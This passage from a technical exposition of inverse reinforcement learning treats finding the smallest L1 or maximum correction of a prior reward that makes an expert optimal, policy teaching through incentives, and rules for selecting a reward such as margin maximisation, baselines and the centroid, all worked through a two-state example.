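|V − 1| + max(0, 5 − V) + max(0, 4 − V) + max(0, 3 − V)

Setting V to the expert's own value, 1, means cutting the three higher rewards to 1, for a total correction of 9. Setting V to the optimal value, V* = 5, means raising the expert's reward to 5, for a total correction of 4. This is the smallest possible total, and every V between 4 and 5 achieves it. Each unit added to the expert's reward adds 1 to the total and removes 1 for each reward that is still higher, so the total falls while at least two rewards are higher and stays the same while only one is.

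V* is always the right potential when the cost of a correction is the total a designer pays in bonuses. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* connects inverse linear programming with incentive design, in which someone sets the conditions under which another person decides. Suppose a designer wants an agent with the prior reward to behave like the expert, and can only pay bonuses. The designer pays each time the agent collects a bonus, so the total payment for bonuses b is b·d_E. The best return under the prior is 0.8 and the expert's is 0.45. Bonuses never lower any policy's return, so the expert's return including bonuses must be at least 0.8, and the payment must be at least 0.35. The bonus of 1.4 for moving in state 1 costs 1.4 · ¼ = 0.35, so no scheme is cheaper. In general, the total payment for the bonuses from V* equals the expert's shortfall in return, which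 is the duality gap.

### Shaping, scale and the zero prior

Adding a shaping reward to the prior does not change the L1 correction. Let F = (E − γP)U for some potential U. Adding F to a reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so r̂ and r̂ + F rank policies identically, and r is feasible exactly when r + F is. The distance from r̂ + F to r + F equals the distance from r̂ to r. The nearest feasible rewards to r̂ + F are therefore the nearest ones to r̂ with F added, and the correction r* − r̂ is the same. The dual gives the same answer, since F·y = 0 for every allowed redirection y.

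For example, replacing the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) by its advantages relative to V* gives the shaped prior (0, −1.4, 0, −0.2). The smallest correction again lowers r(1,stay) by 0.7, which gives (−0.7, −1.4, 0, −0.2). This reward ranks all policies in the same order as (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0).

The proof does not depend on how the observer measures distance, so the result holds for every norm, but only for the original transitions. An observer using the corrected reward in a different environment still has to choose the right shaped version of the prior, and the expert's behaviour in the original environment does not help with this choice.

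Multiplying the prior by a positive factor also multiplies the correction by that factor, because the cone stays the same and every distance to it scales with the prior. The corrected reward depends on the weights only through their ratios.

A prior reward under which the expert is already optimal lies in the cone, so the method returns it unchanged. In particular, it returns zero for a zero prior, so an observer who enters zeros to express no opinion about the reward learns nothing from the expert, however informative the behaviour is. The same applies when the prior is constant or is any shaping reward.

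### Ties after the correction

When the prior r̂ lies outside the cone, the nearest feasible reward r* lies on the cone's boundary. If r* were in the interior, a short step from r* towards r̂ would give a feasible reward closer to r̂, so r* would not be the nearest. Other policies are therefore optimal under r* along with the expert's, as shown in the account of the normal cone.

In the example, the corrected reward (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) gives both the expert and the policy that always stays a return of 0.45. Always staying had the higher return under the prior, and the correction is just large enough to remove that advantage. An agent that plans with the corrected reward may therefore still always stay.

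The tie can also include every policy. Let the prior be (1, 0, 0, 1), which rewards staying in state 1 and moving in state 2, the opposite of what the expert does in both states. The four numbers in the distance formula are 0, 1, 2/3 and 4/3, so the smallest total correction is 4/3. One correction of this size cuts r(1,stay) to 1/3 and raises r(2,stay) to 2/3. The result, (1/3, 0, 2/3, 1), is the shaping reward for V = (2/3, 4/3), and under it all policies are equally good, even though the expert behaved consistently.

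The best redirection for this prior is (1, −1/3, −1, 1/3), which adds flow to both unused pairs. For a smallest correction, every inequality in the lower bound must hold with equality, so λ·y = 0. Neither unused pair can then have a penalty, and the correction consists only of shaping. In the coordinates of the normal fan, u measures how attractive staying in state 1 is after shaping, and v does the same for state 2. Comparing the four numbers shows that this redirection is the best one whenever u > 0 and v < 0, that is, when the prior favours the unused action in both states. If the entries of the prior are independent draws from the same normal distribution, this happens about 20 per cent of the time.

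To avoid ties, the observer can require a margin, as Kim and colleagues do, so that every unused action has a corrected advantage of at most −ε for some ε > 0. A reward r meets this requirement exactly when adding ε to its unused entries gives a feasible reward. So the observer adds ε to the unused entries of the prior, finds the smallest correction as before, and subtracts ε from those entries of the result. With ε = 0.1, the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) becomes (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0), a total correction of 0.8. The expert's return is then 0.45, and the return from always staying is 0.4. The observer has to choose ε, since the behaviour gives no information about it.

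*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses such a margin to teach an agent a desired policy. One of its theorems covers processes in which the agent's actions do not affect how often it visits each state. In a state that the agent visits with frequency ρ(s), the designer caps the rewards for unwanted actions at some threshold and sets the reward for the wanted action ε/ρ(s) above it. Dividing by ρ(s) ensures that always taking a wrong action in that state lowers the agent's return by at least ε, so rarely visited states need larger margins.

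The theorem's threshold makes the raise for the wanted action equal the sum of the cuts to the others, as in a least-squares correction. In the single state with rewards 5, 4, 3 and 1, where the wanted action has reward 1 and the margin is negligible, the threshold is 3⅓. The designer then changes three of the four rewards by a total of 4⅔. The smallest total change is 4, which the designer can achieve by raising only the wanted action's reward from 1 to 5.

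## The smallest maximum correction of a prior reward

In the running example, the smallest total correction cuts r(1,stay) from 1 to 0.3 and leaves the other three entries of the prior alone. An observer may find it hard to believe that one entry was wrong by 0.7 and the others were exactly right. Such an observer can minimise the largest single change instead, which is the distance in the L-infinity norm:

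minimise max_{s,a} |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| over all r in N(d_E)

Let θ be a bound on every change. The changes that a given potential V requires are the same as in the L1 problem, so with δ_V again the advantage under the prior, the problem is the linear program

minimise θ over V and θ ≥ 0, subject to

- |δ_V(s,a)| ≤ θ wherever d_E(s,a) > 0;
- δ_V(s,a) ≤ θ wherever d_E(s,a) = 0.

With 10 states, 4 actions and a deterministic expert that visits every state, this program has 11 unknowns and 50 inequalities, not counting θ ≥ 0. Ahuja and Orlin use the same rule for both norms to recover the corrected objective from the optimal multipliers, but the multipliers differ.

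In the example, staying in state 1 requires 1 − ½V(1) ≤ θ, which makes V(1) at least 2 − 2θ. The expert's two actions require V(1) ≤ ½V(2) + θ and ½V(2) ≤ 0.6 + θ, which make V(1) at most 0.6 + 2θ. Both bounds can hold only if θ is at least 0.35. At θ = 0.35 the potential is (1.3, 1.9), the advantages are (0.35, −0.35, −0.35, −1.25), and the corrected reward is (0.65, 0.35, 0.95, 0).

This solution is not unique. The expert's second inequality, 2·r(2,move) ≤ 3·r(2,stay) − r(1,move), allows r(2,move) to be as high as 1.25, so any r(2,move) from −0.35 to 0.35 gives the same maximum change.

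### The best gain per unit of behaviour changed

The dual of this program compares the expert with other policies. The least maximum correction is the largest value, over all d in Φ other than d_E, of

r̂·(d − d_E) / Σ_{s,a} |d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)|

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is what the expert would gain under the prior by switching to d. The denominator measures how much its behaviour would change. It ranges up to 2, which it reaches when the two policies have no state-action pair in common.

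No correction can be smaller than this ratio. If r is feasible, then r·(d − d_E) ≤ 0, so

r̂·(d − d_E) ≤ (r̂ − r)·(d − d_E) ≤ max |r̂ − r| · Σ |d − d_E|

Some correction attains the largest ratio because, by the distance rule of the previous section, the distance is the largest value of r̂·y over redirections y whose entries have absolute values summing to at most one. Every allowed nonzero redirection is a positive multiple of d − d_E for some d in Φ, and when it is scaled so that the absolute values sum to one, r̂·y equals the ratio for d.

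For the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0), the ratios are:

| Alternative to the expert | Gain | Behaviour changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in 1, stay in 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| stay in 1, move in 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 |
| move in 1, move in 2 | −0.45 | 1.5 | −0.30 |

Here the best alternative is deterministic, but checking only deterministic policies is not enough in general. With the prior (1, 0, −1, 1), the three policies in the table have ratios of 0.75, 0.875 and 0.83. A policy that always moves in state 2 and stays in state 1 with probability 3/5 has the occupancy measure (3/8, 1/4, 0, 3/8). It gains 1.5 and changes behaviour by 1.5, so its ratio is 1. It does better because it uses "1 move" exactly as often as the expert does. The least maximum correction is 1, and only the zero reward achieves it.

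When the largest ratio is negative, its size is the amount by which every entry of the reward could be wrong, in either direction, without making the expert suboptimal. For example, the reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) already explains the expert, and the largest ratio under it is −0.15. The 2001 version of Ahuja and Orlin's dual fixes the sum of absolute changes at one, so it gives −0.15 here, while the 1998 version only requires the sum to be at most one and gives the correct distance of zero.

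### Cycles in a network

For flows in a network, the ratio is the saving per link around a cycle. Any change that keeps every node in balance sends extra flow around cycles, where going backwards along a link removes flow from it. Sending one unit around a cycle with k links changes k flows by one unit each. Ahuja and Orlin prove that the minimum mean cycle, the one with the lowest average cost per link, determines the least maximum correction. Karp's algorithm finds this cycle in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of links.

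One of their examples is a network of eight nodes with a given flow of two units. One unit travels from node 6 to node 8 through node 7. Sending it directly would save 9 and change the flow on three links. Sending another unit directly from node 1 to node 3, instead of through node 2, would save 8 and also change the flow on three links. The smallest maximum correction is 9/3 = 3. The smallest total correction is 9 + 8 = 17, and it changes three link costs by 9, 5 and 3. In Burton and Toint's network, the prescribed route costs 18 more than the cheapest one and differs from it in six links, so some link cost must change by at least 18/6 = 3.

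When the changes are weighted, the observer minimises the largest w·|change|, and each term in the denominator is divided by its weight. For networks this is the cost-to-time ratio problem, also called the tramp steamer problem, of finding the round trip that earns a ship the most profit per day. Ahuja and Orlin divide the cost of a cycle by the sum of its weights, but their constraint implies dividing by the sum of the reciprocals of the weights.

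Cycle algorithms do not carry over to decision processes because flow leaving a state is multiplied by γ and may split among several next states. The amounts around a loop are therefore unequal, as in the redirection (1, −1/2, −1/2, 0) of the example.

### Bounds from the forward problem

An observer who has solved the planning problem for the prior can bound the least maximum correction without solving another program. Let G be the largest loss, over all states, from taking the expert's action once and behaving optimally afterwards. If the expert visits every state, then

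(1 − γ)·G/2 ≤ least maximum correction ≤ G/2

For the lower bound, suppose no reward changes by more than θ. Optimal values then change by at most θ/(1 − γ), and so does the value of taking the expert's action first and then acting optimally. These two values are equal under the corrected reward, so they differ by at most 2θ/(1 − γ) under the prior. For the upper bound, the expert's advantages relative to V* lie between −G and 0, and all others are at most 0. Lowering V by the same constant in every state raises all advantages equally. Raising them by G/2 puts the expert's advantages between −G/2 and G/2 and keeps all others at or below G/2.

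In the example G is 1.4, so the bounds are 0.35 and 0.7, and the lower one is exact. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* credits Ma and colleagues (2019) with first bounding the size of the reward change needed to force a policy by quantities of this kind. It also bounds the least-squares size of the change from below by (1 − γ)/2 times the policy's shortfall in return. The ratio formula raises this bound to half the shortfall, because the denominator is at most 2 and the least-squares size of a change is never smaller than its largest single entry.

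### Concentrated or spread errors

| Quantity minimised | Corrected reward | Total change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| total change | (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| sum of squared changes | (0.53, 0.23, 0.83, 0) | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| largest change | (0.65, 0.35, 0.95, 0) | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Minimising the total correction suits a prior that is mostly right but may contain a few large mistakes, such as a reward that someone forgot to enter. If the errors are independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, the L1 correction is the most probable. Minimising the maximum correction suits a prior whose entries are all about equally imprecise, for instance because someone rounded them or rated them on a coarse scale. If the errors are uniform between −θ and θ with θ unknown, the least maximum correction is the maximum-likelihood estimate of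 θ.

The value of θ also provides a test of the prior. If the observer is certain that every entry is right to within 0.3, the expert's behaviour contradicts that certainty, because at least one entry must be wrong by at least 0.35.

Minimising the maximum correction can change rewards that hardly matter. In the earlier variant with γ = 0.99, where the agent can never leave state 2, the expert is optimal only if 100·r(1,stay) ≤ r(1,move) + 99·r(2,stay). The least maximum correction changes all three rewards by 0.203. Raising r(1,move) by that amount closes only 0.203 of a gap of 40.6, and without it the other two changes would have to be 0.204. The observer should not infer from this increase that the expert likes moving. Minimising the total correction instead changes only r(1,stay), because its coefficient in the inequality is 100, compared with 99 for r(2,stay). That difference is too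 small to indicate which of the two rewards is wrong.

Neither norm guarantees a unique solution. The L1 program has several solutions when changing different entries gives the same minimum total change, and the minimax program leaves entries such as r(2,move) free within a range. An observer can break ties in the minimax program by choosing the reward with the smallest total change among those with the smallest maximum change. In the example, this leaves r(2,move) at 0.

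Weights also work differently under the two norms. In the L1 program they decide which entries change, and in the minimax program they decide how much each one changes. Suppose the observer thinks r(1,stay) could be wrong by 0.1 and the other entries by 0.5, and uses the reciprocals 10 and 2 as weights. The least weighted maximum is

1.4 / (2·0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 1.17

so the three relevant entries change by 1.17 times their tolerances: r(1,stay) falls by 0.117 and the other two rise by 0.583. A result above 1 means that the expert's behaviour is incompatible with the tolerances. With the same weights, the L1 program leaves r(1,stay) alone and raises the other two by a combined 1.4.

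### Making the expert the only optimum

Every reward in the table satisfies 2·r(1,stay) = r(1,move) + r(2,stay), so always staying ties with the expert's policy. To break the tie, the observer can require a margin ε on the unused actions, as with the L1 norm. The ratio formula becomes

[ r̂·(d − d_E) + ε·(weight of d on pairs the expert never uses) ] / Σ |d − d_E|

With ε = 0.1, always staying has the largest ratio, (0.35 + 0.1·0.5)/1 = 0.4. One solution is (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), under which the expert's return is 0.85 and the return of always staying is 0.8. The L1 correction with the same margin, (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0), gave the same gap of 0.05. The gap is half of ε because an agent that always stays spends half its discounted time staying in state 1. An observer who wants a gap of 0.1 must set ε to 0.2.

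For general linear programs, *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) uses Mangasarian's (1979) theorem that a solution is unique exactly when it stays optimal under small enough changes of the objective in every direction. This gives infinitely many conditions. The paper shows that it is enough to require optimality after shifting each coordinate up and down, one at a time. This also keeps the solution optimal for every objective in a small cube. The problem remains a linear program of polynomial size, whether it minimizes the total or the largest change. For a process with 40 state-action pairs, the method repeats the optimality conditions 80 times. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, the margin on unused actions guarantees uniqueness without these repetitions.

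An agent that values entropy always has a unique optimal policy, so no margin is needed. *Reward Advancement* (2019) studies how to add rewards at minimum cost so that such an agent switches to a chosen policy. That policy determines the reward up to a potential, so the designer minimises the cost over potentials.

### Paying an agent to follow a policy

The same mathematics applies when the prior is correct and someone wants to change the behaviour. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) call this policy teaching. An interested party, such as a teacher or an online shop, offers an agent incentives Δ(s) in certain states, and the agent plans with its own reward plus Δ. The incentives cannot be negative, and their expected discounted total must stay within a budget. If the party knows the agent's reward, a linear program finds incentives that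 induce a target policy and minimise this total. Its constraints are Ng and Russell's inequalities applied to the agent's reward plus Δ, with a small ε in place of zero on the right so that the agent strictly prefers the target.

The objective here is the expected payment, so a change costs more if the agent collects it often. Suppose the party wants an agent with the reward (1, 0, 0.6, 0) to move in state 1 and stay in state 2. If the party can pay for actions, the cheapest scheme is again the bonus for moving in state 1, which costs 0.35 apart from the margin. If the party can pay only for states, it must offer 1.4 in state 2, where the agent spends three quarters of its discounted time, so the cost triples to 1.05.

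State incentives cannot strictly induce every policy. Zhang and Parkes give the example of always staying in the current state of a two-state process. As we saw from the normal fan, this policy is optimal only when both states have equal rewards. Zhang and Parkes note that rewards for state-action pairs remove this limit.

When the party doesn't know the agent's reward, it can learn from the agent's responses to incentives. In each round it guesses a reward consistent with the behaviour so far and offers incentives that would work if the guess were right. In the example, suppose it guesses that a bonus slightly above 1 is enough to make the agent leave state 1, and offers 1.1. The agent stays, because it needs 1.4. The party now knows that the required bonus is at least 1.1 and can discard the guess. This process must end because the incentives induce the target under the guessed reward with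 the margin, and so also induce it under all nearby rewards. Each failure therefore excludes a cube of rewards around the guess, and only finitely many such cubes fit into a bounded space. The process stops as soon as the agent follows the target, even if the guessed reward is wrong. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a polynomial-time algorithm in which, with arbitrarily high probability, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

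These methods assume that the agent responds to each offer as if it were the last. An agent that looks ahead could refuse a sufficient bonus in the hope of a larger one. Zhang and Parkes state that a simple teaching rule still works if the agent is patient enough and the target is attainable within the budget.

### When the target is not fixed

Inducing a given policy is a linear program, but choosing which policy to induce can be much harder. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the party has its own reward function and a limited budget, and wants the best policy for itself that it can induce within that budget. This problem is NP-hard, and the proof encodes the knapsack problem as a decision process. The agent passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and raises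 the party's reward by the item's value. The party must therefore compensate the agent for the total weight taken, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed integer program that has a binary variable for each state-action pair. Combined with their elicitation method, it handled processes with 20 states and 5 actions.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* considers a designer who forbids certain actions and accepts any policy that avoids them. Even if the designer cares only about the size of the change, it is NP-hard to approximate the least-squares optimum within any factor noticeably below the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem is hard because exponentially many policies may be acceptable, each with its own normal cone. The union of these cones, like the set of rewards that explain a state occupancy,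 need not be convex. If actions don't affect the transitions, the problem is easy because the designer can treat each state separately and target the allowed action with the highest immediate reward, which requires the smallest change.

For other processes, the paper proposes a local search. It starts from the best allowed policy under the original reward and repeatedly forbids one of the current policy's actions if doing so lowers an objective that combines the size of the reward change with the loss in performance. In a grid where the designer wanted the agent to keep off the grass, the search reduced this objective from 9.46 to 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal. The new route earned less under the original reward but required a smaller change to it.

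## Other rules for choosing one reward

Both corrections of the last two sections need a prior reward that the observer trusts. An observer without one who enters zeros gets zeros back, whatever the expert does, so some other rule has to pick a point in the normal cone. Every reward in the cone has the form

r = (E − γP)V − λ

with penalties λ ≥ 0 on the pairs the expert never uses. A rule therefore has to settle the penalties, which determine how much worse the alternatives are, and the potential V, which matters only if the transitions change. In the running example the two penalties are

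λ₁ = ½·[ r(1,move) + r(2,stay) ] − r(1,stay) on staying in state 1

λ₂ = 3/2·r(2,stay) − ½·r(1,move) − r(2,move) on moving in state 2

### Bounds on the reward

The cone is unbounded, so any rule that maximises something over it needs limits on the reward. The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues requires every entry of the reward to lie between −1 and 1. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues instead restricts the reward to the simplex, where the entries are non-negative and sum to one.

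Neither normalisation excludes useless rewards. The box contains every constant reward from −1 to 1, including zero. The simplex excludes zero but contains the constant 1/(|S||A|), which is 1/4 in the example. It also contains less obvious cases such as (1/6, 0, 1/3, 1/2), the shaping reward for V = (1/3, 2/3), under which every policy returns 1/4. To exclude these rewards, a linear program must either require the expert to beat some other policy by a fixed positive margin or use an objective on which such rewards score badly. It can't just require the expert to do strictly better, because linear programs don't allow strict inequalities.

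### Ng and Russell's margin rule

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses an objective of this kind. Its rewards R depend only on the state, and a₁ again stands for the expert's action in every state. The program is

maximise Σ_s min_{a ≠ a₁} [ (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ](s) − c · Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every a other than a₁, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The bracket is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action minus the same quantity after action a. The first sum therefore adds up, over all states, how much better the expert's action is than the next best one. The second term subtracts c times the total absolute reward, which favours small rewards with many zeros. Replacing each minimum and each absolute value with an extra variable turns this into a linear program with 3|S| unknowns.

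In the example the lead is R(2) − R(1) in both states, so the objective is

2·[ R(2) − R(1) ] − c·[ |R(1)| + |R(2)| ]

The solution is R = (−R_max, R_max) for any c below 2 and zero for any c above 2. Both terms of the objective scale with R, so R_max alone determines the size of the nonzero solution.

The effect of the size penalty is easier to see when we apply the same rule to state-action rewards between −1 and 1, with λ₁ and λ₂ as the two leads. The leads sum to 2·r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) − r(2,move). When c is below 1, the solution is (−1, 0, 1, −1). When c is between 1 and 2, the solution is (0, 0, 1, 0), because lowering r(1,stay) or r(2,move) to −1 would raise the sum by 1 but the penalty by c. When c is above 2, the solution is zero.

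The rule assumes that the expert clearly prefers the actions it chooses. An expert that slightly prefers state 2 behaves identically to one that strongly prefers it, and the rule assigns both the strongest preference the bounds allow. The rule has nothing to maximise in a state where the expert randomises, since the lead there is zero under every feasible reward. The sum also counts all states equally, including those the expert rarely visits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call margin maximisation a heuristic that is justified mainly for imitation.

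### A policy known to be worse

Both papers by Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the expert with a baseline policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be worse. The observer solves

maximise r·(d_E − d_base) over r in N(d_E) with every entry between −1 and 1

where d_base is the baseline's occupancy measure. When nothing better is available, Kim and colleagues suggest the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, since it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions earn the same. For fine-tuning a language model, Kim and colleagues suggest the model as it was before fine-tuning.

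The shaping part of a reward gives both policies the same return, and the expert pays no penalties. The objective is therefore

r·(d_E − d_base) = λ·d_base

which is the total penalty the baseline pays. Zero, constants and all other shaping rewards score zero. Ng and Russell's rule counts only the smallest penalty in each state, whereas this one counts every penalty in proportion to how often the baseline incurs it.

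In the example the uniform policy has occupancy 1/4 on every pair, so

d_E − d_base = (−1/4, 0, 1/2, −1/4)

If the bounds were the only constraints, the best reward would be 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the baseline and −1 wherever it goes less often. That gives

(−1, any value, 1, −1)

with a gap of 1. The solution satisfies both of the expert's inequalities whatever the free entry is. Writing x for r(1,move), they read −2 ≤ x + 1 and −2 ≤ 3 − x.

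The entry x is free because the expert and the uniform policy both use "1 move" a quarter of the time. Changing x changes the penalties, λ₁ = (x + 3)/2 and λ₂ = (5 − x)/2, but not their sum, which is 4. A solver may return any x, but one that stops at a corner returns −1 or 1.

The two corrections of the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) were (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.65, 0.35, 0.95, 0). Both keep staying in state 1 as attractive as the expert's behaviour permits, so always staying ties with the expert's policy. The baseline rule uses no prior and makes staying in state 1 as unattractive as the bounds permit. The expert's policy then beats always staying by (x + 3)/4, which is between 0.5 and 1, and is the only optimal policy for every x. An observer with good reason to think state 1 is pleasant would find this answer much too extreme.

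A different baseline changes the answer:

| Baseline | d_E − d_base | Selected reward |
|---|---|---|
| all actions equally likely | (−1/4, 0, 1/2, −1/4) | (−1, any value, 1, −1) |
| always stay | (−1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, any value) |
| always move | (0, −1/4, 3/4, −1/2) | (−1 to 0, −1, 1, −1) |
| stay in 1, move in 2 | (−3/4, 1/4, 3/4, −1/4) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

Only the reward for staying in state 2 is the same in every row. With always moving as the baseline, the selected reward for moving in state 1 is −1, although the expert moves every time it is there. The baseline keeps returning to state 1, so it moves there more often than the expert does.

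The second and third rows also contain ties. The reward (−1, 1, 1, 1) maximises the gap to always staying, but always moving is then as good as the expert's policy. The reward (0, −1, 1, −1) maximises the gap to always moving, but always staying is then also optimal. The rule guarantees only that the expert's policy is better than the chosen baseline, and only if some feasible reward gives the two policies different values.

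The 2024 algorithm sets the reward to zero on every state-action pair missing from the data, which can also bring ties back. For the uniform baseline, this leaves (0, any value, 1, 0). If the second entry is −1, always staying again ties with the expert's policy.

The chosen reward also depends on the normalisation. Over the simplex, the rule puts the whole reward on the pair with the largest entry of d_E − d_base, giving (0, 0, 1, 0). Doubling this vector and subtracting 1 from every entry gives (−1, −1, 1, −1), so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other value of the free entry weighs the two penalties differently.

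An observer who knows how much worse the baseline is than the expert can impose that gap g as a constraint, r·(d_E − d_base) ≥ g, and use the objective for something else. Kim and colleagues do this for pairs of demonstrators and show that the constraints add up along a chain. If policy A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, every feasible reward puts A ahead of C by at least 0.3. The gaps must be achievable under the reward normalisation. Over the simplex, no reward gives the expert a lead of more than 1/2 over the uniform policy.

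### Positive slack on unused pairs

A more direct remedy for ties is the margin that already served to break them after a correction, a penalty of at least ε > 0 on every pair the expert never uses. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on what it achieves, which for a single optimal expert becomes

r·d_E − r·d ≥ ε · (weight of d on pairs the expert never uses)

for every policy's occupancy measure d. The left side equals λ·d, and every penalty is at least ε.

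Without a prior, the observer might choose the largest ε that a reward in the box can attain. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, this value is 2, and a single reward attains it: 1 for each action the expert takes and −1 for every other action.

To see this, let V be the expert's value function and let s be a state where V is lowest. Every next state has a value of at least V(s), and every reward is at least −1, so the penalty for any unused action in s is at most (1 − γ)·V(s) + 1. Rewards are at most 1, so V(s) is at most 1/(1 − γ) and the penalty is at most 2. The penalty can equal 2 only if even the lowest value, V(s), equals 1/(1 − γ), which means the expert receives a reward of 1 at every step. Any other action with a penalty of 2 must then have a reward of −1.

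In the example this reward is (−1, 1, 1, −1). It is one of the solutions for the uniform baseline, with x = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 2.

The requirement treats an action that the expert never takes as strictly worse than the one it takes. An expert that is indifferent between two actions and always picks the first violates this assumption. At a state the expert never visits, the requirement applies to every action, so an agent pays at least ε for every step it spends there. In the variant where the agent always starts in state 1 and the expert stays there, it becomes

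r(1,stay) ≥ ½·[ r(1,move) + r(2,stay) ] + ε

together with a similar condition for moving back and forth. The expert may never have tried state 2, yet the observer would conclude that going there is a mistake.

### The average of the feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli consider an agent that must act in a new environment without knowing which feasible reward is the true one. Suppose the observer weights the feasible rewards and looks for the policy with the smallest weighted average loss. Under a reward r, a policy with occupancy measure d in the new environment loses max r·d′ − r·d, where d′ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies there. The first term does not depend on the chosen policy, and the second is linear in r, so the best policy maximises r̄·d, where r̄ is the weighted mean of the rewards. This holds for any weights, and also when the new environment imposes a limit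 on long-run cost.

The choice of weights is harder to justify. The cone has infinite volume, so the weights can't be equal over all of it. Ramachandran and Amir earlier proposed spreading the weight evenly over the box from −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some deterministic policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert. Normally distributed rewards do the same in the example, where always staying is optimal for 13.4 per cent of them and always moving for 29.6 per cent.

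They replace the box by the set of rewards r such that, for every policy π that is optimal under r in all states, and for every s and a,

|V^π(s)| ≤ C₁ · k_π and |advantage of a in s relative to V^π| ≤ C₂, where k_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/|S|)

C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The measure is uniform on this set, so equal volumes of rewards have equal weight.

The factor k_π makes the policies equally likely. Choosing a reward that makes a deterministic policy π optimal everywhere means choosing |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) advantages between −C₂ and 0. The map from these numbers to the reward multiplies volumes by |det(I − γP_π)|, and the wider or narrower range of values cancels this. Every deterministic policy ends up with the same volume,

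(2C₁)^|S| · C₂^(|S|(|A| − 1))

In the example, the determinant is 1/4 for always staying, 1/2 for the expert policy and its opposite, and 3/4 for always moving. The corresponding factors are 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 1.15, and each policy receives a quarter of the weight.

The mean reward, or centroid, now follows almost at once. For an expert that visits every state, the values range symmetrically around zero, so the shaping part averages to zero. Each unused action's advantage is uniform between −C₂ and 0 and averages to −C₂/2. The mean reward is thus 0 on the expert's pairs and −C₂/2 on all others. Rescaling it and adding a constant, which changes no decision, gives Lazzati and Metelli's result for a deterministic, optimal expert:

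- 1 if the expert visits s and takes a there;
- 0 if the expert visits s and does not take a;
- 1/|A| if the expert never visits s.

The last value arises because each of the |A| actions in an unvisited state is best for an equal share of the feasible rewards. In the example, the centroid is (0, 1, 1, 0). In the variant where the expert always stays in state 1, it is (1, 0, ½, ½).

For an expert that also values entropy and visits every state, the centroid is log π_E(a|s), up to scale. Choosing the potential V = 0 gives this reward, so that choice can be justified as an average.

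The constants C₁ and C₂ have dropped out, and so have the transition probabilities P, although the inverse linear program depends on them. The rule therefore assigns the same reward to any two experts who take the same actions in the same states, even if those actions have different consequences.

In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, an expert on a 10 by 10 grid moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, every arrow action moves the agent the opposite way. The policy optimal for the centroid largely repeats the expert's actions, and it resembles the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. If the expert wanted to reach cells on the right, repeating its actions takes the agent away from them.

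The equal treatment of policies does not carry over to new environments either. Lazzati and Metelli give a two-state process in which changing the environment makes some policies more likely than others again. They respond that they never assumed the expert's reward was drawn from this measure. They use the measure only to define a compromise between trusting one arbitrary feasible reward and preparing for the worst one.

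### The choices side by side

Each rule's reward can be tested in the original process and in the two altered versions used earlier. In one, attempts to leave state 1 succeed only one time in four, and in the other, the two actions in state 1 have swapped effects.

| Rule | Reward | Original process | Leaving state 1 is hard | Actions in state 1 exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest total correction | (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) | expert ties with always staying | gives up | goes to state 2 |
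| smallest maximum correction | (0.65, 0.35, 0.95, 0) | expert ties with always staying | gives up | goes to state 2 |
| Ng and Russell, R = (−1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | only the expert's policy | keeps trying | goes to state 2 |
| uniform baseline | (−1, x, 1, −1) | only the expert's policy | keeps trying | goes to state 2 if x < 0, remains in state 1 if x > 0 |
| centroid | (0, 1, 1, 0) | only the expert's policy | keeps trying | remains in state 1 |

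Ng and Russell's reward and the centroid differ by (1, 2, 0, −1), which is the shaping reward for V = (2, 0), so no behaviour observed in the original process could tell them apart. After the exchange, they lead to opposite choices. Ng and Russell's rule determines the potential by assuming that the expert cares about states, whereas the centroid determines it by averaging. Ng and Russell's reward is right if the expert wanted to be in state 2, and the centroid is right if the expert liked performing the action called "move".

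Under the baseline rule, the bounds on the reward determine the potential. Shaping rewards do not change the objective, but adding any nonzero one to (−1, x, 1, −1) breaks a bound. Bounding the penalties at 1 instead, and setting V to zero, would give (−1, 0, 0, −1). Adding 1 to every entry turns this into the centroid. An observer with no opinion about V can therefore reach either answer from the same baseline, depending on whether the bounds apply to the reward or the penalties.

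### Grading rewards

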